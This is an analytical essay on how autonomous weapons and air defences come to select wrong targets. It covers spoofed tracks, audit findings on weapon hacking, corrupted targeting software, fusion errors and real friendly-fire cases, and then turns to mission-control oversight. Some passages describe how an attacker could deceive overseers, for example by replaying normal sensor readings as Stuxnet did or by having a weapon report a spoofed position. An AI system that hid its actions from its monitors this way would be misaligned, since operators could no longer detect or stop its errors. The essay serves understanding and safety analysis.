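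### One false track, many weapons

Military ships, aircraft and ground radars use data links to share tracks, which are records of a detected object's position, speed, direction and supposed identity. A weapon can set off towards a track long before its own seeker could detect anything there. If a false track enters the network, every weapon that uses it gets the same error, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive each weapon's sensors separately.

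Repetition can also make a false track look well confirmed. If software averages n independent measurements, each with a typical error of σ, the average has a typical error of

σ / √n

Suppose one radar reports a ship's position with an uncertainty of 400 metres, and three other units relay the report. Software that mistakes the relayed copies for separate sightings will combine all four reports and calculate an uncertainty of 400 / √4 = 200 metres. The true uncertainty is still 400 metres, and if the radar was deceived, there may be no ship at all. Network designers try to prevent this double counting by recording which unit first reported each track, but an attacker inside the network might falsify that record.

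Well-documented examples of false tracks come from a civilian network, the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Ships use it to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio to avoid collisions, and websites collect the broadcasts to map shipping around the world. Early on 19 June 2021, one of these sites, MarineTraffic, showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea. Bateman (2021), in *HMS Defender*, reports that a live webcam showed both ships in port at Odessa, about 300 kilometres away. A few days later, Defender did sail within 12 kilometres of Crimea. Russia claimed to have fired warning shots, but Britain denied this.

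It isn't clear who created the false tracks or how. Todd Humphreys, who led the GPS experiments in Texas, said that it is easy to fake and broadcast an AIS signal, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory. Ships within radio range would then have received the false position too. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at Global Fishing Watch, told Bateman that someone can also simulate a whole track and feed it into the data from a receiver on land. That would deceive people looking at the website but not the crews of nearby ships.

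There have been other false tracks besides those of June 2021. The host of an interview carried by the public radio station KENW (2021) said that Bergman had found false signals for nearly a hundred ships, almost all military, from more than a dozen countries. Bergman described a focus on placing American and European warships in disputed waters off Crimea, and said that someone seemed to have taken care to make the tracks plausible. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* describes a similar case, in which the destroyer had never left port.

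A military data link is much harder to enter than AIS, because AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, while military networks generally encrypt and authenticate theirs. An attacker would need something like a captured terminal or access to a computer already on the network. But authentication only proves who sent a message, so an authenticated message can still be false. If a decoy creates a false track on a radar, the radar's crew will unknowingly report it with valid credentials.

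The webcam in Odessa exposed the false voyage because it was independent of AIS. A missile flying to a reported position may have no such independent check. If it relied on the track to get there, only its own seeker could show that the ship was missing, and the seeker might then find another ship.

### What auditors found in American weapons

GAO's 2018 review gives an unusually detailed public account of how easily intruders could get into weapons under development. The auditors interviewed officials from military test organisations, the National Security Agency and nine major weapons programmes, and studied reports on security tests from 2012 to 2017 in which Pentagon teams played the attackers.

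Nearly all the major weapons that the Pentagon operationally tested in those years had flaws that an adversary could use to make their missions fail. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Several programmes had installed commercial software without changing the default password, which the testers looked up online. More than one team was able to change or delete a system's data, the access an attacker would need to alter a map or a target library.

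The weapons' operators often did not notice the attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In a third test, the intrusion alarm correctly identified the team's activity, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. One programme had also fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

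These results don't give a failure rate for American weapons in service. GAO didn't choose the nine programmes at random, and a programme could still fix a flaw before its weapon entered service. Some officials objected that the testers received more information than a real attacker would have. Test organisations answered that real attackers have far more time, and one test team had only 41 hours. Taking over an operator's terminal also falls far short of making a weapon select a particular wrong target, so the review is better evidence that attackers could get in than of what they could do to an autonomous weapon afterwards.

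Between 2014 and 2018 the Pentagon issued or updated at least 15 policies and guidance documents on weapons cybersecurity, and in 2017 it made cybersecurity a requirement for all weapons programmes. GAO warned that weapons designed under the new rules might take many years to reach service. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 programmes, major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. At that rate, a programme that began in 2017 would deliver around 2029. The report also tracks whether programmes complete key cybersecurity assessments before the milestones that depend on them.

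Cybersecurity rules are stricter than they were a decade ago, but fewer independent testers are available to check the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes a May 2025 order to cut civilian jobs at the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons tests for the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" of weapon systems. Staff also pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a weapon where this had happened.

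### Weaknesses that autonomy adds

Any computerised weapon can have a weak password or a dishonest supplier. In 2017 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tried to separate such problems from those that autonomy creates or makes worse. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard counts software flaws, vulnerable communication links and commercial parts not designed to military security standards among the problems that conventional weapons already have. One flaw can also affect every weapon of the same type. Vignard adds that such a flaw may go unnoticed for longer in an autonomous weapon, because operators have less contact with the weapon.

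Her other category consists of weaknesses "unique to—or particularly acute in" autonomous weapons. If a weapon is out of contact, its users may be unable to tell that someone has compromised it. The longer it stays out, the more time an adversary has to find a flaw, and its users may have no way to repair the flaw remotely or recall the weapon. Learned models are also hard to interpret. They sometimes produce good solutions that no person expected, so odd behaviour isn't a reliable sign of tampering. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo made a good move that baffled experts. Vignard also puts corrupted training data and deceived sensors in this category.

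The difference between a drone with target lock and an autonomous weapon is partly one of degree, since both use vision software and both can lose contact. But suppose a backdoor makes the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher. If a person has already marked a tank for the drone, the mistake doesn't matter as long as the tracker stays on the tank. An autonomous weapon searching for launchers might select the bus and attack it, because it relies on the corrupted software to choose its target.

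Vignard asks readers to imagine an attacker who turns an autonomous weapon against civilians or its own side. There is no publicly known case of anyone hacking an autonomous weapon into striking the wrong target. The best-known precedent she mentions is Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges by making them spin out of control, but it did not redirect a weapon. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because few autonomous weapons are in use, both attacker and victim would have reasons to keep quiet, and the victim might not even know about the attack. Vignard expects that after such a strike a military might have to ground a whole class of weapons while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack.

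## How a faulty sensor leads to the wrong target

A wrong reading has the same effect on targeting software whether an enemy, a loose wire or a careless technician caused it. There is no public inquiry into a deceived autonomous weapon, but several governments have investigated air defences that fired at the wrong aircraft after a sensor or identification system failed. People were still involved in those decisions, and the published findings don't list enemy interference as a cause. But the cases show how a single error passes through a targeting system and what else has to go wrong before it leads to a strike.

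### From a wrong reading to a wrong decision

A radar locates an object by its range, or distance, and its bearing, the direction measured clockwise from north. An error in range moves the object nearer or further along the same line. An error in bearing swings it around the radar by

displacement = 2 × R × sin(θ / 2)

where R is the range and θ the bearing error. An error of two degrees displaces an object 20 kilometres away by about 700 metres. If the radar's north reference is wrong, every object swings through the same angle and they all keep their distances from each other, so nothing on the display looks out of place.

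The software must then work out which measurements belong to the same object. It commonly joins a new measurement to the nearest existing track, within some limit. Suppose a drone has accurately located a bus and a missile launcher 500 metres apart, and a radar 20 kilometres away traces a missile back to its launch point. If the radar's bearing is off by two degrees in the direction of the bus, the launch point appears 700 metres from the launcher but only 200 metres from the bus. The software joins it to the bus and marks the bus as hostile. The drone's accurate measurements then make the error more dangerous by helping a weapon hit the bus.

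Errors in an object's measured position or direction can also cause software to misclassify it. Air-defence software often classifies an object by how it moves, so an error in the measured course can make a departing aircraft look like an attacking one. Missing information can have a similar effect if the software treats an unanswered identification signal as a sign of hostility.

Finally, a decision rule turns the result into an action. For example, it might trigger an attack on anything that the software classifies as a launcher with a score above 0.9. Scores of 0.91 and 0.99 then lead to the same attack, and the rule ignores any doubt about the bearing or about which track the measurement belonged to. Unless the designers made each stage pass on its uncertainty along with its best estimate, the last stage treats the earlier estimates as certain.

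### Why most flagged objects can be harmless

Imagine a weapon that examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. Its software flags 95 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990. On average that gives 9.5 correct flags and 9.9 wrong ones, so

hostile share of flagged objects = 9.5 / (9.5 + 9.9) ≈ 49 per cent

The software is right about 99 per cent of harmless objects, yet half of what it flags is harmless, because there are so many more harmless objects to be wrong about. If interference raises the rate of wrong flags to 5 per cent, the share becomes

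9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16 per cent

Five out of six objects the software flags are now harmless. It still finds 95 per cent of hostile objects, so a commander who judged the weapon by how many real targets it found would notice no change.

A fixed decision rule doesn't adapt to this. If the weapon's user thinks that attacking a harmless object is as bad as sparing a hostile one, attacking a flagged object makes sense only when the object is more likely than not to be hostile. Attacking is therefore narrowly wrong at 49 per cent and clearly wrong at 16 per cent. The weapon will attack in both cases unless its designers gave it a way to detect the interference and raise its threshold.

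In a real war, friendly aircraft can far outnumber enemy targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, studied the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over about 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and fired at two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two of the eleven targets were therefore friendly, even though the batteries wrongly engaged only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. That rate is rough because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

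### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's display had shown an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

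The equipment fault was on the Tornado. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The Tornado's transponder didn't reply. The ground crew had tested the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The Board concluded that a reply on the encrypted channel would have prevented the engagement.

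Patriot's software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, along with flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army analysis, notes that the system even had data showing that the aircraft was one of a pair.

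All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio relay and had poor information about the air traffic around it. The officers who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft hadn't allowed for where the Patriots could fire.

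The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. The British Board's explanation, which lists eight contributory factors, is more convincing. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many earlier exercises. With 41,000 friendly sorties in the war, some friendly aircraft were certain to fail to answer IFF signals, so a system that counted a missing reply as a sign of attack was likely to shoot at one eventually.

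Less public information is available about the other Patriot incidents. On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 south of Baghdad, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board's summary indicates that Patriot had classified one of the two lost aircraft as a ballistic missile. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* reports that on 24 March a US F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar after warning indicators signaled that the system was about to engage him. The Board cautions that the data are often insufficient to establish exact causes.

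### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had raised its alert level a few hours earlier because of tensions with the United States.

Iran's civil aviation authority traced the shootdown to a mistake in setting up the radar. According to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), the unit had recently moved and nobody had corrected for this, which left an error of 107 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west on a heading of 309°. Adding the error gives 056° (309 + 107 − 360), which matches the heading that World of Aviation reports the unit registered. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like an aircraft approaching Tehran from the south-west. By the displacement formula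 above, an aircraft 10 kilometres from the unit would have appeared 16 kilometres from its true position.

On this account, the radar may have measured every angle accurately and still given wrong bearings, because the crew had set the wrong direction as north. None of the published findings attributes the error to the software.

The other failures in Iran's account concern procedure and human choice. According to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), the operator reported the object to his command as a threat, got no answer, and then fired without the required approval.

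Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up a forensic team to examine the evidence. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Global Affairs Canada, 2021), challenges much of Iran's account. In its chapter on the misalignment, *Operator Action #1*, missile experts say the 105-degree error given in Iran's final report is conceivable. But Iran said the unit, an SA-15, had moved only 100 metres. A vehicle of this type would probably drive that distance under its own power, and the crew doesn't normally need to realign it after such a move.

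The team also doubted Iran's claim that the unit stayed on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off, on a night when air defences were supposedly on high alert. The timing matters because a misaligned radar can be detected by comparing its readings with known traffic. The chapter *Command and Control Failures* points out that the error would have skewed the direction of every target. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* argues that the unit had very likely discussed earlier departures from the same airport with its command. If so, the crew had several chances to notice that airliners were appearing in the wrong part of the sky, whereas they would have had hardly any if the radar had been on for only a few minutes.

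Both governments had an interest in the result. Iran was investigating its own armed forces and could limit the blame by concentrating on one operator, while Canada wanted to hold Iran's leadership responsible. Iran also withheld so much information that Canada's team had to rely on outside experts for much of its analysis. The misalignment is plausible but depends on Iran's account. The Canadian team has a stronger case that a wrong bearing shouldn't have been enough for a launch, since an SA-15 crew should be able to distinguish a large airliner from a cruise missile, and a properly working command would have known about the flight.

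### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second missed the other by one or two plane lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but didn't fire. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

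In this case, several sources of information had failed or weakened within a few hours. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators as saying that the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system showed out-of-date returns, produced spiralling tracks, and failed to match its returns with the data shared between ships. Link 16, the group's data link, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had kept its main radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

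Software was part of the problem. Navy officials said the fault in how the identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the system that combines a warship's sensor data and controls its weapons.

The people on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Its crew also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. This was like setting the number of friendly aircraft in the base-rate example to zero, so any unidentified contact was bound to look hostile.

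Their mistaken trust in the IFF had a similar effect. Take 1,000 aircraft and missiles again, with 10 hostile ones that never answer an IFF signal. If the system fails to get a reply from 1 per cent of the friendly ones, about half of the silent objects are hostile. If it fails for 20 per cent, there are 198 silent friends, and the hostile share is

10 / (10 + 198) ≈ 5 per cent

Silence is weak evidence when the equipment often fails, but a crew can allow for this only if somebody tells them about the failures.

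Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The battle watch captain gave no order to stop the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report that something was wrong.

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak cohesion in the group, and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. It doesn't mention the sensors, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' list of failing equipment and the money spent on repairs. Training still mattered, since a crew that knew its IFF was unreliable could have tried to identify the jets some other way. The public version of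 the investigation is too heavily redacted to show how much each cause contributed.

### When sensor fusion corrects an error and when it spreads one

The Gettysburg had one of the most modern Aegis installations in service, with advanced networking and sensor fusion, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. The cruiser still shot down a friendly F/A-18F, because fusion helps only under certain conditions.

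It works best when the sensors fail independently. In the example with interference, one sensor wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless objects, and only 16 per cent of what it flags is hostile. If the weapon attacks only when two independent sensors of this quality both flag an object, the expected numbers are

hostile: 10 × 0.95² ≈ 9.0

harmless: 990 × 0.05² ≈ 2.5

Requiring both sensors to flag an object raises the share of flagged objects that are hostile to 78 per cent, but the system then misses about one hostile object in ten. If the same interference causes both sensors to flag the same harmless objects, the share stays at 16 per cent.

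A second sensor can't reveal an error it shares with the first, and shared sources of error aren't obvious from a list of equipment. If two radars on one vehicle took north from the same badly aligned reference, they would show flight 752 in the same wrong place, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Civil flight data would have been a much better check because they didn't depend on the unit's alignment. Iran's military coordination centre had those data, but Iran never showed whether the unit received them.

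Fusion can also fail because of how it weights the sensors. A common method gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its expected error, so that precise sensors count for more. Suppose a satellite receiver normally has an error of 5 metres, and a camera that matches the ground to a map has an error of 50. The receiver gets 100 times the weight. If spoofing then shifts its position by 1,000 metres, the combined position is

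(100 × 1,000 + 1 × 0) / 101 ≈ 990 metres

from the truth. The software calculates an expected error of just under 5 metres for this result, slightly better than for the receiver alone. The correct camera reading has made almost no difference to the position and has increased the apparent confidence in it. To avoid this, the software has to check whether the two readings disagree by more than their normal errors could explain, before it averages them.

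An aircraft can send a valid IFF reply and still appear as unknown if the software doesn't attach the reply to the aircraft's radar track. This is one reason the investigators' remarks about unmatched IFF returns on the Gettysburg matter. The Defense Science Board had described the same weakness in 2005. It wrote that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that air-defence systems routinely share data and match their tracks.

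Better links would have helped in 2003, but they also give an error more ways to spread. If the system uses a false track to aim a camera, the camera may find some other object there, and the software may count that object as confirmation of the track. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adds that complex systems have many shared connections between components, so when something fails, it isn't necessarily clear which component is at fault.

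### Confident errors in unfamiliar conditions

Engineers could read Patriot's classification criteria and see that they were too broad, but a vision model has no written criteria to check. Its behaviour is also hard to predict when a scene differs from its training images.

*Known Unknowns*, a 2021 UNIDIR study by Arthur Holland Michel, examines data problems in military autonomous systems. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, he calls conflict environments "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and argues that they will always vary more than the limited data used to build and test a system. The article also describes a video from October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company showed off a targeting algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked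 a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. One video can't show how often such errors happened, but the company presumably chose it to make a good impression.

The software can give a high score to such an error because of how it calculates scores. A simple classifier gives each class a raw score s and converts these into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of class k = e^(sₖ) / (sum of e^s over all classes)

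A drone like the one Scaleout tested has only three classes, which are missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. It might give a milk tanker, which is long and has a cylinder on top, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The formula turns these into 94, 5 and 2 per cent after rounding, so a simple classifier would report a launcher with 94 per cent confidence. That number means only that the tanker resembles a launcher more than it resembles the other two classes. Designers can add a class for everything else, or score each class separately as many detectors do. This helps, but the scores still depend on the training images, and no set of images contains everything a drone might see.

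A score that was accurate in tests can be wrong on a battlefield with a different mix of objects. Suppose launchers made up half of the test images, and 95 per cent of the objects that scored 0.95 were launchers. Among objects with that score, launchers outnumbered everything else 19 to 1. If only one object in 100 on the battlefield is a launcher, the odds fall to 19 to 99, so an object with the same score has about a 16 per cent chance of being a launcher. An engineer who knows the real proportions can correct for this, but has no comparable correction for types of object or weather that the tests left out.

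AI researchers call a model brittle if its performance drops rapidly outside the conditions it was trained in. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Varied training images don't fully solve the problem, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well in trials in temperate Europe may make it worse in the tropics, even if the original training images included tropical scenes. The paper argues for regulation and doesn't measure how large the effect would be in a weapon.

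Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepts that autonomous systems may well outperform people under normal conditions, but warns that they may "fail, and fail badly" outside the limits of their programming. A person who sees an odd shape in fog can decide it is too unclear to judge, but a vision model can do this only if its designers built in a way to abstain. The designers have to set the threshold for abstaining using the conditions they thought to test.

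Interference alone can create conditions unfamiliar to the software, because smoke, glare or a damaged lens changes the whole image. In most cases the software will probably miss its target, but sometimes it may give the wrong object a high score, and a second camera running the same model is likely to make the same mistake. A radar or an infrared sensor would be a better check, though infrared software can also make mistakes. Popular Science describes how it might mistake the heat of several radiators for a group of people. If this error never appeared in testing, soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until after the shooting.

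## Why no one notices or stops a weapon that has gone wrong

A weapon that has selected the wrong target may still have several minutes to fly, and a weapon carrying more than one missile may go on to attack other wrong targets. The people and systems of mission control are responsible for aberration detection, which means noticing that a weapon has departed from its intended behaviour while someone can still stop it. Designers can also build automatic checks into the weapon, but an attack that deceives its sensors may deceive those checks too.

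### What mission control needs

To notice and stop a weapon that has gone wrong, mission control needs a source other than the weapon itself for the weapon's location. It also needs a description of what the weapon should be doing, such as a planned route or a boundary, and a person or program to compare the location with it. Finally, it needs a working way to abort the mission.

If any of these is missing, the others are of little use. A radar track reveals nothing if nobody compares it with the plan, and an operator who sees the error but has lost the radio link can only watch. Suppose each of the four works nine times in ten, and their failures are independent. All four then work together in

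0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent

of cases. The failures probably aren't independent in war, because an adversary who spoofs a weapon's navigation may well be jamming its radio link too.

### How a test range stops a missile

A missile test range has all four. Before a test, engineers calculate the planned path and draw limits that keep the missile away from towns and shipping. Radars and cameras on the ground then follow the missile, so the range doesn't depend on the missile's own navigation. A computer continually predicts where the missile would land if its engine stopped. For level flight, ignoring air resistance, that point lies ahead of the missile by

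distance = v × √(2h / g)

where v is its speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. A missile flying at 300 metres a second and a height of 2,000 metres would land about 6 kilometres further on. It covers another 1.5 kilometres if the safety officer takes five seconds to react, so the officer has to decide while it is still at least 7.5 kilometres from the limit.

The officer ends the flight by sending a radio command. A separate receiver on the missile, with its own battery, then shuts down the engine or sets off a charge that breaks up the missile. The officer doesn't need to know what went wrong, because the command is the same for a broken gyroscope as for a software error.

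A test range can do all this because it controls the area, tests one missile at a time and has nobody jamming its radios. An operational weapon may fly hundreds of kilometres beyond the reach of its users' radars, often so low that the Earth's curvature would hide it anyway. Mission control may then have only the position that the weapon reports, and one crew may be watching dozens of weapons.

Mission control also has more difficulty knowing what an autonomous weapon should be doing. It can treat a five-kilometre deviation from a pre-programmed drone's route as an error, but an autonomous weapon has a search area and a list of target types, and may turn or switch targets at any time. On a map, a justified switch looks the same as one caused by a decoy. Mission control can check that the weapon is inside its search area, but it can't judge the choice of target without a picture of the target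 and some knowledge of what else is there.

Many combat weapons have no receiver for a destruct command. A receiver would add weight and cost, and an adversary might be able to use it to destroy the weapon. In September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram accidentally launched a live Harpoon anti-ship missile, which flew 34 kilometres and exploded among trees, destroying four empty holiday cottages. The crew almost certainly knew the missile had launched, but it had no link through which they could call it back.

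### Damage potential

Scharre defines damage potential as the damage that a failed autonomous system could do before a person could correct it. It depends partly on the hazard of the task. Driving through a crowded street, for example, is more hazardous than toasting bread. A weapon's hazard depends on its explosive power and its intended targets, since a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks. Damage potential also depends on how long the failure lasts, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

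Scharre gives no formula, but the greatest possible number of wrong attacks is

the smaller of M and T / Δ

where M is the number of munitions on board, T the time from failure to correction, and Δ the time between attacks. If a weapon attacks every five minutes and it takes an hour to correct the failure, there can be up to 60 / 5 = 12 wrong attacks. A weapon with four missiles can make only four, but it will have fired them all after 20 minutes, and a correction after an hour will prevent nothing.

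The correction time includes the time it takes to understand the problem, which can be long even when people know something is wrong. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve's indicator light had also failed, and the control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve. In that time, a weapon attacking every five minutes could make 28 attacks with enough ammunition.

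An anti-radar weapon that searches for longer has more chances to find a wrong target. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. Each can hit only one target. If the first Harpy hits a wrong one, its users can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air. Scharre imagines a reusable drone that hunts radars with several missiles. If a person had to approve each target, they could stop the drone after one mistake, but without that check it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

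Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one that a person controls. But it can still do more harm overall. Suppose a weapon that needs approval for each attack fails on one mission in 100 and makes one wrong attack each time, while an autonomous weapon fails on one in 1,000 and makes 12. The averages are

with approval: 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 wrong attacks per mission

autonomous: 0.001 × 12 = 0.012 wrong attacks per mission

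The autonomous weapon is ten times as reliable but still makes slightly more mistaken attacks. These numbers are invented, and 12 is the worst case, since a weapon may find nothing else to attack after its first mistake. But they show that a low failure rate alone doesn't make a weapon safe.

### Keep the radio link or cut it?

Mission control can correct a weapon only if it can communicate with it. But an adversary can jam a radio link, and the link's transmissions help the adversary locate the weapon and the crew controlling it. An adversary who breaks into the link can also send false commands, and a forged abort order could bring down a whole fleet.

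Militaries have strong reasons to build weapons that work alone. Operators don't have to transmit from near the front, and the weapons can react faster than a person could. Against an adversary who jams every frequency, the practical alternative may be to have no usable drones.

The link is worth keeping because someone outside the weapon may know things that its sensors can't detect. UNIDIR lists several possible causes of failure, including a change after launch in the circumstances that justified lethal force. For example, a ceasefire might begin or refugees might move into the search area, and a drone with perfect sensors might still attack. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, writes in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that the operator of a launched swarm is at best an observer. The operator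 could abort the attack only if the links still worked.

The effect of jamming therefore depends largely on what the weapon does when it loses the link. If it aborts, the defender can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, jamming leaves it unsupervised. A weapon could also continue but attack only targets that a person had already approved, as the Pentagon's 2012 directive required of semi-autonomous weapons. This is safer, but it gives up the ability to find new targets, which many users want from autonomy.

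Instead of constant video, a drone might send a short burst of data every 20 minutes, which is harder to locate. If mission control then needs five minutes to respond, the longest correction time is 25 minutes. At the rate in the earlier example, that allows five wrong attacks instead of 12. A weapon could also carry a receive-only link for an authenticated abort command. It would transmit nothing for an adversary to locate, but mission control would need another way to see what the weapon was doing. An adversary could still jam either kind of link. Operating without a link is easier to justify for a short attack on warships far out at sea than for a long search near a town or a border.

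### How an attack can deceive mission control too

A working link can carry false information. If a spoofed drone reports its computed position, mission control sees only the "ghost" aircraft from Humphreys' animation, following the planned route. Operators may compare the reported position with the plan and never find a difference, however often the drone reports, because every report comes from the same spoofed receiver.

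A control station can independently check a drone's reported position by sending it a radio signal and timing the reply. After subtracting the drone's known processing delay, the station can calculate the distance between them. Suppose the drone reports that it is 40 kilometres away, but the signal takes 367 microseconds to travel there and back. The drone is 55 kilometres away, so its reported position must be wrong. This method only works over a direct radio link. Mission control could also check the position with radar or a second aircraft.

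Corrupted software can hide much more than a wrong position. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Ralph Langner, a German security engineer who analysed its code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and raised the pressure in the centrifuges. The plant's operators saw plausible readings and had no reason to intervene. An attacker who controlled a weapon's software could similarly send old video or an invented track to mission control. The operators would need information from outside the weapon to detect this. No such attack is publicly known.

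A live picture helps an operator more against some deceptions than others. If an adversarial pattern makes a vision model classify a bus as a missile launcher, a person looking at the image will probably still see a bus. A good full-size dummy may deceive both the person and the model. An operator who sees only a symbol marked "launcher" instead of the image can't catch either mistake.

### Petrov's doubt

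The best-known case of a person catching a sensor error happened on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction because he thought a real American first strike would involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

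Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false, but he had a clear idea of what a real attack should look like, and the warning didn't match it. An operator following an autonomous weapon over unfamiliar ground would usually have much less idea what to expect.

In Scientific American, Sharkey claims that an autonomous system with the same inputs would have decided to fire. Scharre says more carefully that it would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. The programmers could have required radar confirmation or a minimum number of missiles before it fired, but only if they had foreseen this kind of false alarm.

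Petrov's case is also weaker evidence for human supervision than its fame suggests. Kania (2018) points out in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that another officer might have trusted the system. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning if he had passed it on. His scepticism would have been a disastrous mistake if the missiles had been real.

### USS Vincennes

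On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports that all 290 people on board died. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats.

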